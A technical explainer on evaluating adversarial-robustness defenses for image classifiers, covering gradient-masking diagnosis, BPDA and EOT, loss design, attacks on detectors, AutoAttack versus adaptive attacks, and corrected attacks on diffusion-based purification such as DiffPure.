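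An evaluator can find the operation that stops an attack by switching off the defense's operations one at a time and repeating the attack. If accuracy under attack drops sharply when one is off, that operation either makes the model more robust or masks its gradients. The evaluator can then test the adversarial images from that attack on the full defense. If they fool it where the direct attack failed, the operation was masking gradients.

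Some operations that seem to block gradient-based attacks need no substitute. One defense compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it, to protect against attacks that change only a few pixels. The original evaluation used only images made against the undefended network. Every step of the compression is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues rewrote it in a library that computes gradients automatically and ran an existing attack through the whole system. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for a network with no defense.

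The last step is to check for mistakes in the attack. Zhang and colleagues save their attacked images to disk and check them with a separate script that loads only the original defense and data. They describe this precaution after correcting a bug in their first attack. The script should check the perturbation limit as well as the label.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Suppose a defense applies a step t to the image and passes the result, u = t(x), to a classifier c. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

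$$\nabla_x L\big(c(t(x)),y\big)=J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(c(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=t(x)}$$

where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of the step's outputs with respect to its inputs. If the step rounds each colour value, J_t is zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole gradient. BPDA replaces J_t with the derivatives of a differentiable function g that gives roughly the same output as t:

$$\text{forward: } u=t(x),\quad L=L\big(c(u),y\big)$$

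$$\text{backward: } \nabla_x L\approx J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(c(u),y\big)$$

The forward pass still uses the real step, so the loss and predicted label are those of the real defense, and only the gradient is approximate. Many defenses try to clean the image and return something close to it, so the evaluator can often use g(x) = x. J_g is then the identity matrix, so the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image passes back to the original image unchanged. The same method works for a step in the middle of a network.

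In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, rounding to the nearest tenth with BPDA takes one line:

`u = x + (torch.round(10 * x) / 10 - x).detach()`

The value of `u` is the rounded image, but `detach()` makes the library treat everything in the brackets as a constant in the backward pass, so its derivative is 1.

A defense that rounds colour values to one decimal place passes 0.63 to the classifier as 0.6. Ordinary PGD gets a gradient of zero and leaves the value at 0.63. If the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value, PGD with BPDA and a step size of 0.008 moves the value to 0.638, 0.646 and 0.654, all within the perturbation limit of 0.031. The loss doesn't change during the first two steps because the classifier still receives 0.6. On the third, the classifier receives 0.7 and the loss rises.

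A poor substitute gives gradients that point in the wrong direction. ME-Net is a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using BPDA with g(x) = x and measured 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in line with the original paper. This substitute assumes that the reconstruction is close to the original image, but they found that it looked more like the image with the pixels still missing. Using BPDA only for the reconstruction, and the true gradient for the deletion, did not help. The bigger problem was randomness, and averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered accuracy to 15%.

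They then attacked ME-Net's classifier without the deletion and reconstruction and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network slightly robust, so a better attack on the full defense would probably not have lowered its accuracy much further.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" used BPDA to differentiate through gradient steps that were part of the attack's loss. Tramèr and colleagues warn against such uses, because BPDA only suits functions that are already almost differentiable.

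### Choosing the loss

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the search finds the highest possible value.

A defense for CIFAR-10 trains ten detectors adversarially, one for each class. One version labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. That score can rise without changing the label, because the true class's score may rise too. If the true class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 1, raising both by 5 takes the wrong class to 6 but leaves the true class ahead by 3.

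A better loss for a target class t is the difference between its score and the highest other score:

$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x')$$

This is −3 both before and after the change. Once it becomes positive, the attack raises the target's own score so that the defense accepts the image. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD towards each of the nine wrong classes and lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. They used targeted attacks partly because a good loss is often easier to write for one wrong class than for all of them at once.

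The loss should also have a usable gradient. One defense trains the network to place each image near a fixed point for its class, then assigns the label of the nearest point. Its largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so the cross-entropy gradient vanished. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the distance to each wrong class's point instead of using cross-entropy, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

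An inconsistent loss can still produce a strong attack. EMPIR is a defense in which three networks, two of them with low-precision arithmetic, vote on the label. The simplest attack averages their probabilities, but the average can disagree with the majority vote. If two networks give a wrong class 60% and the true class 40%, and the third gives the true class 100%, the average favours the true class by 60% to 40%, but the vote goes to the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but tried the average anyway, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031. EMPIR's inventors had reported 13.5% at the larger limit of 0.1.

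Sometimes the original loss is fine but the search is badly tuned, as in the ten-step PGD test of the ensemble trained for diversity. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. PGD starts near the original image, so Tramèr and colleagues next tried an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

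### Three defenses that failed for different reasons

#### k-winners-take-all

Most networks pass the output of each layer through a function that sets negative values to zero. The k-winners-take-all defense instead uses a function that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 5, 3 and 2.99 become 5, 3 and 0. If a tiny change in the image raises the last value to 3.01, the result is 5, 0 and 3.01. The network's output therefore jumps repeatedly as the image changes. Between jumps the loss is almost flat, so an attacker can't use its gradient to predict how the next jump will change the loss.

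The inventors designed the defense to invalidate gradients and tested it mainly with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with images transferred from a separately trained copy. They called the transfer attack the strongest black-box attack, but they had not tried attacks that query the defended network directly. Two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally, and Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

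Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then estimated the slope of the loss over a wider area, using 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% at 8/255, and that of an ordinarily trained one from 13.1% to 0%. The attack takes at least two million passes per image, over 200 times as many as AutoAttack makes on an image that withstands all of its attacks. Anyone repeating it should consult the released code, because the text describes an estimate from finite differences while the printed formula averages gradients.

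The leaderboard result is for another network, a DenseNet-121, at a limit of 0.031. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give its claimed accuracy as 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, accounted for more than ten points of the drop. They therefore ran Square Attack again from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack shows a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The 7.40% doesn't contradict the 0.16% because the networks differ. Nobody has reported results for the stronger attack on the leaderboard's network.

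#### Error-correcting codes

This defense assigns each class a string of zeros and ones, such as 0110, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then picks the class whose string best matches the predictions. Its inventors hoped attackers would struggle to fool enough networks at once, and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

They also measured nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, and took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. But no classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy at that limit, so the attack had failed. It failed because of how the code combined the networks. The code applied a sigmoid to each output, took the logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the sigmoid of 20 to exactly 1, where its computed derivative is zero.

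Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm from the attacked copy and replaced cross-entropy with the CW loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and kept any adversarial image found during the search. Accuracy fell below 5%. At 100 steps per run, this search takes up to 4,500 gradient computations per image.

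#### Mixup inference

Mixup inference blends the input with other images before classifying it. The strongest version makes 15 blends, each 60% input and 40% random image from another class, and averages the network's logits over them. This blending reduces any change to the input by 40%, so a change of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255 in each blend.

The inventors' code shows that they ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the resulting changes, although their appendix describes averaging gradients. Averaging the changes weakens the attack because they can cancel out. If one run raises a colour value by 8 and another lowers it by 8, the average leaves the value unchanged. The inventors should also have suspected a weak attack because accuracy fell only from 63.4% under an oblivious attack to about 57% under the adaptive one.

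Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through all 15 blends at every step, with new random pictures each time. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending, so the gain from blending shrank from about 14 points to 1.4. They did not try more steps because blending made the attack slow, so the true gain may be even smaller.

### Attacks on detectors

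An attack on a classifier with a detector succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. Every detector also rejects some clean images, and researchers usually fix this false-positive rate, often at 5%, before comparing results. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that rejected every image would catch every attack.

The obvious approach is to add the two goals together, L = L_classifier + λ·L_detector. The weight λ is hard to choose because the detector term has little effect if λ is too small, and the label never changes if λ is too large. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" added four terms in this way and gave three of them the same fixed weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term would dominate the search.

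An attack can instead pursue the goals in sequence. In another version of the defense with ten adversarially trained detectors, described earlier, a separate classifier chooses the label and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the input. The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier predicted "dog" while the frog detector had the highest score, the attack raised the frog detector's score, which had no effect on whether the input was accepted. Tramèr and colleagues chose one target class, fooled the classifier into predicting it by a small margin and then raised only that class's detector score. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

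Another method makes the attacked image resemble a clean image of another class inside the network. If z(x) stands for the logits and xₜ is a clean image of the target class, the attack minimises

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

Any detector that uses only the logits then receives roughly the same input as it would for a clean image. The evaluator can match the features of an earlier layer in the same way.

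"The Odds are Odd", a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change, shows why matching logits works. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label back. The detector can detect both. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Matching logits reduced this to 17%, and to 10% for a version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detector caught none. The inventors had already tried averaging over noise, but with the ordinary PGD objective, which still produced overconfident images.

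Logit matching will probably work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, because its logits are much harder to move to those of another class within the perturbation limit. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well this detector would work on such a classifier.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" required yet another approach. It checks that noise doesn't change the prediction much and that a few gradient steps can still change the label. The assumption is that an adversarial image can't pass both tests, since confident images are far from the boundary and images near the boundary are sensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident adversarial image x′ and searched along the straight line back to the original:

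$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Every image on this line is within the limit if x′ is. An initial search over 1,000 values of α was slow and sometimes failed because the right value was below 10⁻⁴. A binary search reaches that scale in about 14 halvings. It moves away from the boundary when the image is too sensitive to noise and towards it when the label is too hard to change. If neither test passes, the search starts again from a new adversarial image. This search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defense detected no attacks.

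The only audio defense among the thirteen also uses a detector. It transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcript. Its inventors' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, which can't happen if an attack works properly. Tramèr and colleagues targeted the same sentence in both transcripts and succeeded every time. The median change they needed rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

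### The attack on "ensemble everything everywhere"

The attack by Zhang and colleagues on this 2024 defense shows how much each step of the procedure can add. The defense makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds them all into one network. It takes a prediction from each of several layers and combines these predictions with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax shifts each layer's logits so that the largest is 0, then shifts each class's logits so that the largest across the layers is 0, and outputs the third-largest value for each class.

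The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each row below the PGD row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | What the change repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | Too short a search for such noisy gradients |
| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | Gradients that CrossMax masks |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | Noise in each gradient |
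| Up to 100 draws, up to 400 steps, CW loss | 11.3 | Remaining noise and a poorly suited loss |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because of its many steps. The largest improvement came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average in the copy of the defense used to compute gradients. CrossMax outputs a single ranked score for each class, so each score depends on at most two of the layers, and a small change in the image can switch which ones, whereas an average always uses every layer. Zhang and colleagues then tested the resulting images on the original defense with CrossMax. They worked much better than images made directly on the full defense, which suggests that CrossMax had not made the model robust.

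Averaging over random draws lowered accuracy by only about five points at first. It might have lowered accuracy more if it had been added before CrossMax was removed, since the effect of each change depends on those already made. The last row combines several changes, so the table doesn't show which of them mattered most. With 100 draws at each of 400 steps, attacking one image takes 40,000 gradient computations.

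These figures come from 100 test images. Zhang and colleagues repeated every test ten times because the defense is random, and the standard deviation was about two points. That doesn't include the variation from the choice of images, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points at 11.3% and almost 10 at 61.8%. The fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large to be chance, but the sample is too small to tell whether the true value of the lower figure is closer to 8% or 15%.

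A version of the attack based on APGD reduced robust accuracy to 13.8%. It also used the copy without CrossMax and averaged over 100 draws, but it started with three times the allowed perturbation limit and gradually reduced it to 8/255. When an image counted as robust only if it survived both attacks, robust accuracy was 10.9%.

### The neural ODE on the leaderboard

A similar attack worked on the stable neural ODE, a defense on the leaderboard that doesn't use randomness. This defense adds a block to an existing robust network. The block takes the network's features as the starting point of a differential equation and solves it numerically. The inventors designed the equation so that small disturbances would die out. Accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists a best known accuracy of 64.20%, obtained by combining AutoAttack with images made by running APGD on the base network.

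The attack that produced the transferred images ignores the added block, yet the images fool the full model where AutoAttack fails. This suggests that the block masks gradients. Transfer was also much more promising here than against k-winners-take-all, because the source was the same network that the defense builds on.

The base network has its own entry, with 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack alone, the block seemed to add 4.7 points. With the transferred images, the defended model is 2.4 points below its base, although its clean accuracy is higher (93.73% compared with 92.23%). There is no longer evidence that the block improves robustness, but these results don't prove that it reduces robustness, because both robust accuracies are upper bounds.

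### Can a fixed attack be enough?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work is necessary. Croce and colleagues created RobustBench to produce results that others could compare and reproduce. An earlier project, RobustML, had collected claims about defenses and relied on outside researchers to attack them, but they say this didn't happen often enough. A fixed attack gives every entry at least one serious test, and its results are repeatable. When they ran AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 model with four random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 0.016 points. The evaluation took 11.8 hours on one GPU.

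An early version of the RobustBench website argued that robustness could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks if the benchmark restricted which models it accepted. The later FAQ in the RobustBench software package qualifies this to "mostly without adaptive attacks", and calls adaptive attacks useful but very time-consuming and "not standardized by definition". The introduction reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page acknowledges that evaluation in general requires adaptive attacks and describes them as complementary to AutoAttack.

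Croce and colleagues accept that their restrictions could discourage research on the excluded defenses. They argue that a reliable ranking of some defenses is better than an unreliable ranking of all, and say they will relax the restrictions if standard tests for the other kinds become available.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defense, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They recommend that researchers focus entirely on adaptive attacks and move results from standard attacks to an appendix. AutoAttack's inventors had tested four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied. On two of those four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors.

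Much of the evidence against AutoAttack comes from mixup inference, ME-Net and "ensemble everything everywhere", defenses that RobustBench would not accept because they use randomness when they classify. The 50-point error on "ensemble everything everywhere" shows the danger of using AutoAttack outside its intended range, but it doesn't refute the claim that AutoAttack works within that range. The ensemble trained for diversity supports RobustBench's position, since APGD broke that defense without any tailoring.

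Only five of the 99 AutoAttack scores on the leaderboard have fallen noticeably under stronger attacks. Most of the other entries are ordinary networks that differ only in their training, and many may never have been tested with a serious adaptive attack.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all defenses even though both met RobustBench's restrictions. Those two defenses were flagged with a warning, but MeanSparse was not. Together, the restrictions and warnings reduce the need for adaptive attacks, but they don't identify every defense that needs one.

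Adaptive results depend on who builds the attack. The two attacks on "ensemble everything everywhere" began as separate evaluations by different researchers, and their results differ by 2.5 points. A gap that size hardly matters when a claim of 62% falls to 11%, but it makes it hard to rank two defenses that are one or two points apart, because the one with the lower score may have faced a better attacker.

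## Evaluating randomised and purifying defenses

A randomised defense can label an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The evaluator has to average out this randomness while searching for adversarial images, then decide how many runs must give a wrong label for an attack to count as successful. RobustBench doesn't accept such defenses, and AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one of them, "ensemble everything everywhere", by about 50 points.

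Let ξ stand for the random numbers that the defense draws, and f_ξ(x) for the label it gives with those numbers. The attacker normally has to choose the image before the defense draws ξ, so robust accuracy becomes

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\Pr_{\xi}\big[f_\xi(x')=y_i\big]$$

If the defense labels an image correctly on 70% of runs under the best possible attack, that image contributes 0.7 instead of 0 or 1.

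### Averaging gradients over random draws

EOT replaces the gradient from a single run with the average over K runs:

$$g_K(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f_{\xi_k}(x),y\big)$$

Here ξ₁ to ξ_K are independent draws, and the loss uses the network's scores, not just its predicted label. If the gradient for one colour value has variance σ² across draws, the average over K draws has variance σ²/K, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

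An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each colour value, and noise is most likely to flip that sign where the true gradient is small. Suppose the true gradient for every colour value is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The table shows how often the averaged gradient has the wrong sign, and how much one step raises a linear loss compared with a noise-free step.

| Draws per step | Wrong signs | Progress per step |
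|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 35% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 400 | 2% | 95% |

With too few draws, the attack makes little progress and the defense looks more robust than it is, as happened with parametric noise injection.

PGD uses new draws at every step, so some of the gradient errors also cancel out over the attack. Lee and Kim (2023) used 20 draws at each of 200 steps, or 4,000 gradients per image, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. An evaluator can double the draws and the steps separately to see which one limits the attack.

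An attack can still be weak even when averaging its gradients over more random draws no longer lowers accuracy. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of draws when attacking DiffPure, its purification defense. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off at five draws, and the paper used 20 to be safe. It reported 70.64% robust accuracy, but later attacks lowered this by more than 20 percentage points. The gradients in the original evaluation probably contained a systematic error as well as random noise, and averaging removes only the noise.

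### How DiffPure works

Purification rebuilds the input image before classifying it. DiffPure does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It has three steps:

1. **Add noise.** The defense mixes the image x with random noise z, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$. In the version for attacks at 8/255, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use, this noise typically shifts a colour value by about 41 of its 255 levels, five times as much as the attacker may.
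2. **Denoise.** The diffusion model removes the noise in 100 small steps. At each step the network estimates which way to move the image, and the defense makes a small move in that direction and adds a little fresh noise.
3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier, which needs no adversarial training, labels the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much destroys the object in the picture. Purification also increased the time to classify one CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 seconds to 10.56 seconds.

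*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. This is a problem for attacks that use BPDA with the identity function as the substitute, because this substitution relies on purification returning roughly the image it received.

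Lee and Kim compared BPDA with attacks that differentiate through the defense itself. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP and GDMP are other purification defenses that denoise in repeated steps, and DISCO uses a network that predicts clean colour values.

| Defense | BPDA | Gradients through the defense |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
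| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

ADP uses at most eight purification steps, so its inventors could have computed exact gradients but tested it with BPDA anyway.

A weak attack can also hide the harm done by part of a defense. GDMP guides each denoising step so that the result stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured 75.23% accuracy without guidance and 75.59% and 74.02% with two kinds of guidance, so guidance seemed to make no difference. When the attack used gradients through the defense, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 24.06% and 6.88% with it. Guidance apparently preserves the adversarial perturbation along with the content of the picture.

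### Three ways to compute the gradient

A machine-learning library normally stores the intermediate results of every layer to compute a gradient. DiffPure runs a large network 100 times in a row, so computing its gradient this way takes about 100 times as much memory as a single denoising step. Lee and Kim could differentiate directly through at most 20 denoising steps with 40 GB of memory. Attackers have used three methods to get around this limit.

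Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation. A second equation, solved in the opposite direction, reconstructs the image's path and computes the gradient along the way. The method doesn't need to store intermediate results, and the gradient would be exact if the solver took infinitely small steps. Nie and colleagues tested it on a one-dimensional example with a known gradient, where the error shrank with the step size. That doesn't guarantee a small error with a real diffusion network and 100 steps.

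In Lee and Kim's surrogate process, the attacker's copy of the defense denoises in fewer, larger steps. The attacker differentiates directly through this copy and tests the resulting images on the real defense. For DiffPure, Lee and Kim used 20 steps instead of 100.

Exact recomputation, also called checkpointing, stores only the image after each denoising step. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover the results needed for its gradient. After using the chain rule to pass the gradient to the previous step, the attacker frees the memory used for the finished one. This requires an extra forward pass through every step, but storing 100 CIFAR-10 images takes only about 1.2 MB. Kang, Song and Li (2023) used this method in *DiffAttack* and found that memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 diffusion steps.

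Lee and Kim also tested a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients through. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of both versions under the same PGD attack, with a WideResNet-28-10 and 512 images.

| Defense | Adjoint | Surrogate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 74.38 | 46.84 | not computed |
| Deterministic version, 10 steps | 70.47 | 36.41 | 35.96 |

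In the second row, the surrogate was nearly as good as the exact gradient, but the adjoint method was almost 35 points worse. The deterministic version shows that randomness alone can't explain the high adjoint result.

If the surrogate has too few steps, the attack can overestimate robustness. On DiffPure, accuracy rose from 46.84% with a 20-step surrogate to 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four. Lee and Kim's own defense, which purifies the image eight times with gradually increasing noise, uses 470 denoising steps, but the strongest surrogate they tried has only seven. The 55.82% robust accuracy they report is therefore probably too high.

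Even the surrogate takes a lot of computation. With 200 PGD steps, 20 draws and 20 denoising steps, attacking one image requires 80,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network. Lee and Kim estimate almost ten days on one A100 GPU for one experiment with 30 denoising steps, which explains why most evaluations use a few hundred images. On Tiny-ImageNet, each pass would also process four times as many colour values.

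### DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10

All the results in this table use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and count the label from a single purification of the attacked image.

| Source | Network | Images | Gradients | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | classifier only (oblivious) | AutoAttack | 89.58 |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64 |
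| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | adjoint | PGD | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | surrogate | PGD | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | probably 128 | exact | DiffAttack | 46.88 |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | surrogate | PGD | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | probably 128 | exact | DiffAttack | 45.31 |

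The oblivious attack did not measurably reduce DiffPure's accuracy from its clean value of 89.02%, although the same images fooled the undefended classifier every time. Nie and colleagues also ran Square Attack, a black-box attack, under which accuracy was 85.42%. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. Their gradient attack reduced accuracy more than Square Attack, as it should, but it was still far from the strongest attack possible.

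With surrogate gradients, PGD did almost 17 points better than AutoAttack. This may be partly because PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100. AutoAttack's APGD also sets its step size by checking whether the loss has improved, and with a random defense, a lucky draw can look like an improvement. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purification.

The close agreement between 46.84% and 46.88% is partly a coincidence, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kang and colleagues used a different attack, and their reported accuracies under it are all multiples of 1/128 (46.88% is 60 out of 128), which suggests they used 128 test images. The margin of error would then be almost nine points. On the larger network, the two results differ by 5.8 points.

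Liu and Wei cite a similar figure, 45.83%, from the developers of ADBM, another purification method. They also cite 16.8% from a test in which the attacker knows the random draws. They don't give the network or the number of images for either figure. The 16.8% also has a different threat model, so it doesn't show a further decline from the other figures.

The corrections changed how purification compares with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure was 5.4 points ahead of the best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% accuracy under PGD for one such network, about 19 points more than for DiffPure.

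The results also contradict Nie and colleagues' finding that purification makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust. One such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy on its own, 58.24% with purification, and 52.97% when the purification used more noise. These tests used only five denoising steps, so the results may not carry over exactly to the full defense.

DiffAttack combines exact gradients with an extra loss. DiffPure's denoising should retrace the path along which it added noise, and the extra loss pushes the two paths apart at several points. Kang and colleagues argue that the extra loss helps because gradients can vanish or explode over such a long computation. Their comparison with the adjoint attack changes both the gradients and the loss, so it can't show how much the extra loss contributes.

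### Gradient errors in earlier attack code

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, a paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, argue that even the attacks with supposedly exact gradients contained mistakes. Recomputation is exact only if the second run repeats the first, and only if the attacker includes every route by which the input affects the result. They found these problems in earlier code:

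- Attack tools processed random draws one at a time, so evaluators could afford only a few at each step. Kassis and colleagues run them in parallel and use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
- A popular library for solving the denoising equation rounds the times of the steps. Code that ignores this runs the diffusion network at slightly different times when it recomputes a step.
- Some code did not reproduce the original random noise. This hardly affects DiffPure, where the noise is simply added and has no influence on the derivative, but it can mislead attacks on guided defenses.
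- In GDMP, guidance lets the input affect every denoising step directly. Earlier attacks left out these routes. The guidance is itself often a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which libraries don't compute by default.
- The code for DiffHammer, another attack on purification, used a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate in place of exact gradients.

Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and repeated the attacks on a WideResNet-70-16, using 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They purified each attacked image ten times. The first two columns of results show the share of images that the defense labelled correctly all ten times, and the last shows the share whose most common label was correct.

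| Defense | Attack | All ten correct, earlier code (%) | All ten correct, corrected code (%) | Majority correct, corrected code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard attack | 36.91 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| GDMP | Standard attack | 31.05 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
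| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

The earlier figures come from the paper that introduced DiffHammer. For the standard attack, that paper used PGD while Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack, so the gradients aren't the only difference in those two rows. But accuracy fell by at least 12 points in all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance.

With corrected gradients, the specialised attacks hardly beat the standard one. Under majority vote on DiffPure, DiffAttack matched the standard attack and DiffHammer broke three more images out of 256. On GDMP, DiffAttack broke six more, while DiffHammer did clearly worse. On ImageNet, DiffAttack did 9.4 points worse than the standard attack. DiffAttack's extra loss therefore seems to have helped more by compensating for faulty gradients than by exposing a separate weakness.

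Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with a single purification, as earlier papers had done. They measured 48.05% after only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation. The 48.05% is no lower than the results of Lee and Kim or Kang and colleagues, who used stronger settings in other respects. DiffPure's 17.19% therefore depends heavily on the stricter rule for counting successes.

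Missing gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a defense that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attack without the guidance gradients gets almost no information about how to change the image. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. Under the corrected attack, which includes these gradients, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

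### Single label, any failure or majority vote

Suppose a defense mislabels an image with probability q on each purification, independently of the others. All N labels are then correct with probability (1 − q)^N. The table compares this rule with the other two, counting a five-to-five tie in the vote as correct.

| Mislabelled purifications | One label correct | All ten correct | Majority of ten correct |
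|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

If a randomised defense misclassifies an image 10% of the time, the probability that it classifies the image correctly on ten independent tries is only 0.35. If every clean image had this error rate, the defense would have 90% clean accuracy when scored on one prediction per image, but only 35% if all ten predictions had to be correct. An evaluator who compared that 90% with an attacked accuracy of 35%, measured by requiring ten correct predictions, would attribute a 55-point drop to the attack when the defense's own randomness caused all of it.

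A fair control applies the same rule to clean images, with the same number of tries. Under the any-failure rule that Kassis and colleagues describe, the evaluator purifies the image ten times after every attack step and stops at the first error, which allows up to 1,000 chances over 100 steps. An image that the defense misclassifies once in a thousand purifications on average would survive all of them with a probability of 0.37. The control would therefore purify the unmodified image 1,000 times. Alternatively, the evaluator can finish the attack and then test the final image on ten new draws, so that chance errors during the search don't count as successes.

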